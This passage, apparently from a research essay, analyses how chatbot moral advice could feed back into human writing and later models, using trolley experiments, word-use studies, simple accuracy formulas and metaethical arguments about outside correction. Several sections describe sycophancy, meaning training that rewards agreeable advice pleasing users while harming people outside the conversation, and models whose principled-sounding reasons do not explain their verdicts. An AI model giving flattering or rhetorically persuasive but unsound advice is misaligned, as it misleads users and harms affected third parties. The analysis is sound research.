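None of these experiments measured whether r falls. Landes and colleagues mention deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse, but only as a risk. Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues later tested participants without the chatbot, but on cases the participants had already judged or discussed with it. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the conversations also changed how people evaluated social and political policies, which shows that the influence spread to other questions but not that people lost skill.

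A proper test would give some people verdicts, others reasons and others nothing for several months, and then give everyone unfamiliar cases. Researchers would still have to decide which answers were correct. They could avoid part of this problem by testing whether people notice when a new fact matters. People who disagree about a daughter's duty to an abusive father can still agree that it matters whether he is dying and whether he still threatens her.

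### From belief to writing

The best evidence that people pass on what they pick up from models concerns words. According to *Role Reversals* in Communications of the ACM, Hiromu Yakura, Levin Brinkmann and others analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. Speakers began to use more of the words that models overuse, such as "delve", "realm" and "meticulous", even on religious podcasts.

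Developers can transcribe speech and train models on it, so one model's words can reach later models through people. But someone can say "delve" without adopting any opinion. Some speakers may also have been reading scripts that a model helped write, and so repeating its words without having absorbed them.

The method worked because models use certain words much more often than people used to, so a sudden rise in those words suggests that models are the source. Moral verdicts can't be traced this way. For example, people were saying that children owe abusive parents nothing long before chatbots existed. If more people say it now, the cause could be chatbots, a popular memoir or a change in how therapists talk.

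AI detectors have the same problem with individual texts, because they check only for a model's style. Suppose two daughters post the same sentence about their fathers. One worked out her view over ten years, and the other got it from a chatbot last week. No program can tell from the sentence alone which daughter got her view from the chatbot.

Asking authors whether a model influenced them would not help much either. In the first trolley experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made differed according to the advice they had received. They expected only 67% of other people to have made the same judgement without advice. A persuaded author may sincerely describe a model's opinion as her own. To detect the influence, researchers would need a record of what she thought beforehand or a comparison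 with similar people who had not consulted a model.

Text by people whom a model has persuaded may still be rare compared with the 24% of web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. Suppose a tenth of the people who wrote the other 76% consulted a model about their subject, and a fifth of those adopted its view. Their pages would make up about 1.5% of the total. Both fractions are guesses, and they leave out people who got a model's opinion from someone else. But if they are roughly right, models currently add far more to the web by writing text than by persuading writers.

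People may also write differently when they expect a model to learn from them. *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Participants who thought their choices would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, at a cost to themselves, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. Later models may therefore learn how people think others should behave, which can be stricter than how people ordinarily behave themselves.

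### From writing to the next model

A chat assistant learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast amount of text, which might include the woman's forum post. In post-training, the developer shapes its answers using chosen examples, ratings and sometimes a written standard. A moral view that became more common on the web could influence the model during pretraining, but post-training could then remove that influence.

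AI models' moral answers can change faster than human opinion does. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put two trolley dilemmas 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model that reasons before answering. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart in 2024. When asked whether to pull a lever so that the trolley would kill one person instead of five, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When asked whether to push a man off a bridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did 40.1% of the time.

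People did not become that much more utilitarian in four months. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that better logical ability may favour utilitarian reasoning over personal rights, which are harder to calculate with, or that developers may have introduced their own moral judgements. The test used only two famous dilemmas and required a yes or no, so it may not reflect how either model would advise someone facing a real decision. Still, it shows that two models from the same company can give very different moral advice for reasons other than what users have recently written.

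Instructions can change a model's advice without new training. Lyu and colleagues got GPT-4o to produce opposite moral arguments by giving it different principles, and the chatbot in Hong Kong gave arguments for strictness or leniency depending on the user's first rating. A company could probably make its assistant defend a duty to parents, whatever view was most common in its training text.

The simple model can allow for this. Let w be the weight of people's current writing in the next model's answers, and let c be the accuracy of everything else that shapes them, such as the developer's written standard. The next model's accuracy is then wh + (1 − w)c, where h is still the share of people who are right after advice. In the long run, models settle at

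m* = [w(1 − d)r + (1 − w)c] / (1 − wd).

With r = 0.7, d = 0.2 and w = 0.5, models end up right about 81% of the time if c is 0.9, and about 59% of the time if c is 0.5. The share of people who are right differs much less, at 72% and 68%, because most of them still judge alone. In this example, a developer would increase a model's reliability more by improving the standard than by protecting the web from AI-influenced text.

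The size of w is the main gap in the evidence. Researchers could measure it by pretraining two models on text that differs only in the share of moral writing that takes one side of a question, giving both the same post-training, and comparing their answers. Pfeffer and colleagues' comparison cannot replace this experiment because the two OpenAI models differed in many ways.

Neither these studies nor the WildChat study of ChatGPT conversations followed a moral view all the way from a model's advice, through people's beliefs and writing, to a later model's answers. Pfeffer and colleagues say that researchers have rarely considered whether machine advice and human behaviour reinforce each other, and call for studies that track the moral reasoning of people and machines over time.

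Researchers could run a small version of the loop with existing methods. They would randomly assign people to models that give different moral advice, ask them some weeks later to write about the question without help, train new models on what they wrote, and ask those models the same question. The effect might be hard to detect. If the two starting models differed by 20 percentage points in how often they say that a child owes an abusive parent nothing, the two groups of people would differ by 4 points with d = 0.2, and the new models would differ by 2 points with w = 0.5. Detecting the 4-point difference reliably would take about 2,500 people in each group, more than any of the experiments on advice recruited in total.

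## Whether anything outside the loop can correct moral errors

In the simple model of the loop, people who judge unaided pull later models towards their own accuracy, r, and a developer's written standard can do the same. If both are wrong about a question, neither can correct the error. Ending such an error requires outside correction, which is information that bears on a moral question but did not come through the loop.

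The next day's weather shows when a forecast was wrong. But suppose a model wrongly advises a woman to take in her violent father. He moves in, the household is unhappy, and people who thought she owed him care still think so. Optimists about the loop believe that moral errors leave other evidence, such as suffering or inconsistency. Pessimists reply that people interpret that evidence using the same beliefs that led to the error.

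### Inherited and live correction

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) calls a model's output answerable to the facts if a mismatch between the two can change what the model produces or what people accept. A model trained on human writing can have derivative answerability, because people corrected many of their mistakes before they wrote, and the effects of those corrections survive in what the model learned. Live answerability requires a way for a new mismatch to change the output now.

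His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might produce it with a calibrated instrument, and a model might produce it because such numbers are common in lab reports. Both could be right, but only the laboratory would report a different number if the sample contained a different amount of lead.

Derivative answerability also depends on why people made the earlier corrections. Propagandists constantly revise their work to suit an audience or a party, so a model trained on propaganda inherits those revisions without becoming more accurate.

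Even a live route may fail to repair errors. Reynolds says that a system has corrective control only if it meets five conditions:

- Relevant changes in the facts reach the system.
- The system can register a mismatch.
- The check does not simply repeat the error it is supposed to catch.
- The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The system can make the change in time.

An accurate alarm that everybody ignores meets the first four conditions but not the fifth.

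Reynolds limits his account to empirical questions and does not discuss morality. He contrasts empirical questions with mathematics and logic, where checking a proof can expose an error without any observation. Extending his distinction to moral claims requires also assuming that people have sometimes corrected their moral views because those views were wrong, and not only because fashion or power changed. If the long argument over slavery was such a correction, a model that condemns slavery has derivative answerability on that question. But it may have no way to detect an error that nobody has noticed.

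Some correction happens within conversations. If the woman returns to say that her father has hit her son, the model will probably change its advice. But Reynolds points out that a correction made in an ordinary chat doesn't last beyond that chat. Stored memory might carry it into her later conversations, but another daughter in her position would still get the old advice.

Training on people's ratings shifts what later users hear towards what raters approve of. Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target. In programming, developers can instead reward answers that pass an independent test. The closest equivalent for moral advice is a written standard, which may itself be wrong.

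### How moral beliefs could match moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Many realists also hold that moral facts cause nothing, in which case no instrument could detect wrongness the way a thermometer detects heat. These realists must explain why people's moral beliefs would be right more often than chance.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, regards this correlation between beliefs and independent truths as the main thing realists must explain. He offers a third-factor explanation, in which neither the beliefs nor the truths produce the other and something else accounts for the match. Two clocks can agree in this way because the same person set them both. Enoch's argument has three steps:

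1. Evolution favoured moral beliefs that led people to act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce.
2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. The beliefs that evolution favoured therefore tend to recommend things that really are somewhat good.

For example, evolution favoured the belief that parents should feed their children, and feeding children is good partly because it keeps them alive. Jones allows a testimonial foundationalist to borrow this account of reliability.

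The best-known challenge to realists on this point is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that they face two bad options. The first is to say that evolution's influence on our moral beliefs had nothing to do with moral truth. In that case, our beliefs could be true only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda with only the wind and tides to steer it.

Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. Street replies that a simpler explanation accounts for the same beliefs. People who thought they should return favours did so, and gained from the cooperation, whether or not the belief was true. By contrast, we can't explain why it helped to notice cliffs without assuming that there were cliffs. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral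 facts by arguing that the three main objections to it fail.

Enoch's explanation avoids both options because it connects evolution to moral truth without claiming that anyone detected that truth. Its weak point is the second step, that survival is good. This is itself a moral belief, and evolution would have made people find it obvious even if it were false. *moral lottery* (2011) quotes a similar objection to realists who can only repeat that their own values are among the true ones. According to the objection, they are no better placed than someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the New York Lottery.

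Realists can answer that we cannot defend any belief without relying on other beliefs. We cannot show that eyesight is reliable, for example, without using our senses. But those tests could have shown that eyesight was unreliable, for instance if things that looked close were always out of reach. It is harder to see how the argument about survival could have failed. Street imagines people who had evolved more like lions, with males feeling called on to kill offspring that were not their own. Those people could have argued that spreading one's own line is at least somewhat good, and concluded that evolution had made their moral beliefs reliable too.

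### When approval selects moral beliefs

Street argues that the same problem arises for any cause of our moral beliefs, not only evolution, that meets two conditions. First, the cause must be influential enough that most of those beliefs would be in doubt if it distorted them. Second, its effects must have a better explanation than that it tracks moral truth.

User approval seems to meet the second condition. If raters reward agreeable advice, models will learn to give it, whether or not it is morally correct. The first condition does not hold today. People get most of their moral beliefs elsewhere, and they deferred only modestly in the experiments on everyday dilemmas. But approval could become more influential as later generations learn from models it has shaped.

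A realist can reply that the older influences still act through approval, because people judge advice using attitudes that evolution and centuries of argument have shaped. If those attitudes roughly match the moral facts, approval will tend to favour correct advice too. The realist could also offer a new third factor, namely that people tend to approve of advice that helps them live well, and that living well is good.

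The pessimist's best answer is that approval measures how the advice seems to one person in the conversation. The woman's father does not rate the reply, and neither do her children, who may have to live with him. Our ancestors had to get along with neighbours who could retaliate, while a chatbot can win a user's approval with advice that harms only other people.

Approval can weaken the match even without this bias. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, people's attitudes favour the right one 70% of the time, users' approval matches those attitudes 80% of the time, and the training objective matches users' approval 80% of the time. If the mismatches are random, approval favours the right answer 62% of the time, and a model that always gave the answer its training rewarded would be right only 57% of the time.

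So the third-factor explanation can still hold when approval is added, but it supports less confidence in later models than in the people whose attitudes started the process. It works best where what pleases the user is also good for everyone else. Developers could restore some of the match by rewarding models for considering people outside the conversation, but somebody would have to judge what those people are owed.

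The new third factor might also come to seem obvious for the wrong reason. After many generations of advice selected by approval, people might find "what users approve of is good for them" as hard to doubt as "survival is good". The claim's plausibility would then not be evidence that approval had kept them close to the truth.

### When people's attitudes set the standard

Street avoids her own dilemma by rejecting realism and sketching a constructivist view, on which moral truth depends on which of a person's value judgements would survive scrutiny in light of all the others. Philosophers call the end point of this scrutiny reflective equilibrium. On this view, breaking our bones is bad because we evolved to think so and the judgement survives scrutiny. There is no lucky match between evolved values and independent moral truths to explain, and it does not matter how people first came to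 have their values.

This still leaves room for mistakes. The woman may believe she owes her father a home, although her other values, such as keeping her children safe, would lead her to reject that belief if she thought it through. A model that repeats the belief to her is wrong by her own standard. A verdict therefore doesn't become correct just by becoming popular, though the loop could make it correct by changing enough of people's other values.

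Suppose that people, after full reflection, would now rate how much a child owes an abusive parent at 10 out of 100, while the models' rating is 30. Over several generations, AI advice about family and forgiveness changes what people care about, so that after full reflection they would choose 25. The models' error has fallen from 20 points to 5, although their rating never changed.

Whether anything has gone wrong depends on whose reflection counts. A constructivist who judges each generation by its own values cannot call later generations mistaken. She can still object on behalf of people today, who may not want a chatbot's popularity to determine what their grandchildren value, though the grandchildren might not share that objection.

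Constructivists could also restrict which reflection counts. As *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* notes, philosophers who base moral truth on people's responses rarely count all of their actual responses. Constructivists might exclude values acquired through flattery, for example, but they would have to explain why flattery disqualifies a value when a parent's scolding does not. If they say flattery leads people away from the truth, they rely on a standard that does not depend on people's responses. They could instead say that people would reject flattery on reflection, but the loop might change that attitude too.

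Expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, hold that moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe independent facts. Street leaves their views out of her argument. An expressivist who condemns slavery can also condemn it in an imagined future where the loop has led everyone to accept it, because she is expressing her own present attitude towards that future. She would say that people had become worse, but they could say the same about her. The loop would have changed their ideas of moral improvement along with their views on slavery, so they would see no error to correct.

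On either view, values and experiences that did not come from AI advice can still correct moral errors from outside the loop. They protect people from adopting views that conflict with their own deeper values, but they cannot show that those values are right independently of what anyone thinks.

### How much correction is enough

In the earlier case where everyone defers and each new model loses 5% of the correct answers, accuracy falls towards zero. If outside correction repairs a share k of the wrong answers in each generation, accuracy settles at

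k / (k + 0.05).

If people instead overturn right and wrong answers equally often, it settles at k / (2k + 0.05).

| Share overturned per generation (k) | Only wrong answers overturned | Right and wrong answers overturned alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 14% |
| 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 80% | 44% |

*Long-run accuracy when everyone defers and each new model loses 5% of correct answers.*

Even slow correction prevents total failure, but challenging the models' answers more often helps much less if correct answers are as likely to be challenged as mistaken ones. A useful source of correction must therefore be connected in some way to what makes an answer right, and it must also affect later models.

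### The testimony of people harmed

People who suffer from a practice know what it did to them without being told. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune answers Street by appealing to pleasure and pain. Moral facts may depend on how an experience feels but not on what anyone judges about it. If so, a daughter who describes living in fear of her father is reporting something that bears directly on what she owes him, regardless of the models' output.

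But her testimony doesn't settle the question. If she refuses to take her father in, he may suffer too, and somebody has to weigh his loneliness against her fear. People can also suffer from practices that are justified, such as fines. And if she first asked a chatbot whether what happened counted as abuse, the loop may have affected how she describes it.

The greater difficulty is getting such testimony to the models. Few enslaved people could publish, some victims die or are too frightened to speak, and animals cannot testify. A model that favours the majority view may learn little from the accounts that do exist. Developers could look for these accounts and give them more weight, but they would first have to recognise who was being harmed, which is hardest when nearly everyone accepts the practice causing the harm.

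### Experience of consequences

Experience can expose the factual mistakes behind bad moral advice. A model may tell the woman that her father is too weak to be dangerous, or that daughters who refuse to help nearly always regret it. The father's behaviour could prove the first claim false, and a survey could test the second. If people support a practice mainly because they are wrong about its effects, better information may be enough to change their minds.

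Consequences are less useful for correcting moral errors when people agree about what happened but disagree about how much it matters. Suppose the father is comfortable in his daughter's home but she is miserable. Someone who thinks children must make sacrifices for their parents may see her misery as a sacrifice she ought to make, not as evidence that taking him in was wrong. The daughter also cannot observe how she would have felt if she had refused. If she had refused and felt guilty, her guilt might have come from a belief about duty that she learned from a model.

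The feedback is also slow. It may take her five years to decide that taking him in was a mistake, and by then developers may have trained several new models. She may not remember that a chatbot advised it. In Reynolds's terms, the mismatch is not specific enough to show what needs changing, and it arrives too late. Developers could partly fix this by asking users and the other people affected, long afterwards, how the advice turned out.

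### Argument and consistency

Someone might think that a daughter owes an abusive father nothing but that a son must look after an abusive mother. If she can find no relevant difference between the cases, at least one of her views is wrong. She has discovered this without observing anything, much as a mathematician discovers a contradiction. But she cannot work out from the contradiction alone which view to give up.

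Street argues that if evolution's influence on our values had nothing to do with moral truth, the realist cannot rely on reflection to correct them. When people reflect, they judge some of their values by others. If most of those values are mistaken, this is like cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools. People who had learned nearly all their moral views from mistaken models would have the same problem, because reflection could make their beliefs perfectly consistent while leaving most of them wrong.

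Her objection is weaker if people begin with a fair number of correct beliefs, as Enoch's explanation implies. Their mistaken views are then more likely to conflict with correct ones, and resolving these conflicts will improve their beliefs on average as long as they keep the correct view more often than they drop it. When they argue, people can also draw on testimony from others whose views the loop has not shaped.

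Models could help by finding inconsistencies that people miss, but there is reason to be cautious about their arguments. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the moral explanations of 13 models and found that most fell into the two highest stages of a scale of moral development, unlike those of human adults. Some models gave these principled explanations for choices that fitted a much lower stage. The models were also unusually consistent across dilemmas. Principled language and consistency are therefore poor evidence that a model's stated reasons explain its verdict, or that the verdict is correct.

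Challenging an argument step by step is a better test than whether a listener finds it convincing. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) does this with the critical questions that argumentation theorists attach to each type of argument. The idea is that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail when someone questions particular inferences. For example, if a model appeals to gratitude, one could ask whether the father did anything to earn it. The paper also cites evidence that leading models now persuade people better than prepared human debaters do, which could make invalid arguments harder to spot.

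### Writing from before language models

An archive that ends in 2021 contains arguments, memoirs and court cases from people who had never asked a chatbot what was right. Developers who accumulate text keep this material, and they could give it extra weight or use it to check whether new models have drifted.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno object that clean data cannot restore the independence of living people. This objection matters most for new questions, such as whether to let a grieving child talk to a chatbot that imitates her dead mother. Earlier writers had views on grief and deception, but someone has to apply them to the new case, and those people may already have consulted a model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare AI advice to the printing press, which also shaped what people thought and so what was worth printing. Print took generations to change people's thinking and left a partial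 record of the change, whereas conversations with models are mostly private. It may therefore be hard to find out which living people are still independent.

An archive is still useful for comparison. If a new model's view of abusive parents differs from the one in the archive, something has changed and is worth looking into. The difference does not show whether the new view is an error or an improvement.

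Giving old writing too much weight would preserve old errors. For centuries, English law held that a husband could not rape his wife, and the courts abandoned that rule only in 1991. A model that relied heavily on earlier writing would tend to reproduce the attitudes behind the rule.

The formula for a model with another influence on its answers shows when an archive helps and when it does harm. Suppose the archive supplies half of each model's answers, people's current writing supplies the rest, and half of people defer to the model. If 70% of people would judge a question correctly unaided but only 30% of the archive is right, about 57% of people end up right, down from 70%. If 30% of people would judge it correctly unaided and 70% of the archive is right, about 43% end up right, up from 30%. The archive therefore helps when moral opinion is getting worse and does harm when it is getting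 better, so using it well requires some idea of which is happening.

An archive is therefore probably more useful as a check on models than as the main source of their moral views. If an old view is wrong, using it as a check does little harm.

### People who do not consult AI

Unlike an archive, living people who avoid AI can answer new questions. Comparing their answers with a model's can also reveal some mistakes, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose they and the model disagree on 30 of 100 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them correct. One side must be wrong on each of those 30, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. Researchers could then examine those questions more closely, using arguments and the testimony of people affected.

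This test misses every mistake that the two sides share. Reynolds suggests judging a check by how often it repeats the original source's errors. Measuring that requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in morality. People who never use chatbots may differ from other people in age, religion or education, and some may avoid AI because they distrust all outsiders. Their views would be independent of the models but not necessarily more accurate.

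People who do not use chatbots may not stay independent of them. A man who has never used one can still get its answers about abusive parents from his sister, his doctor or a newspaper. As more people consult models, people who have not heard a model's answers even second-hand will become rarer and probably less typical.

Besides relying on people who avoid AI completely, researchers could ask users to write down what they think about a question before they consult a model, and keep those answers separate from what the users say afterwards. This would preserve some independent judgement on questions that the users had not yet discussed with a chatbot, but years of earlier advice would still affect what they notice and care about.
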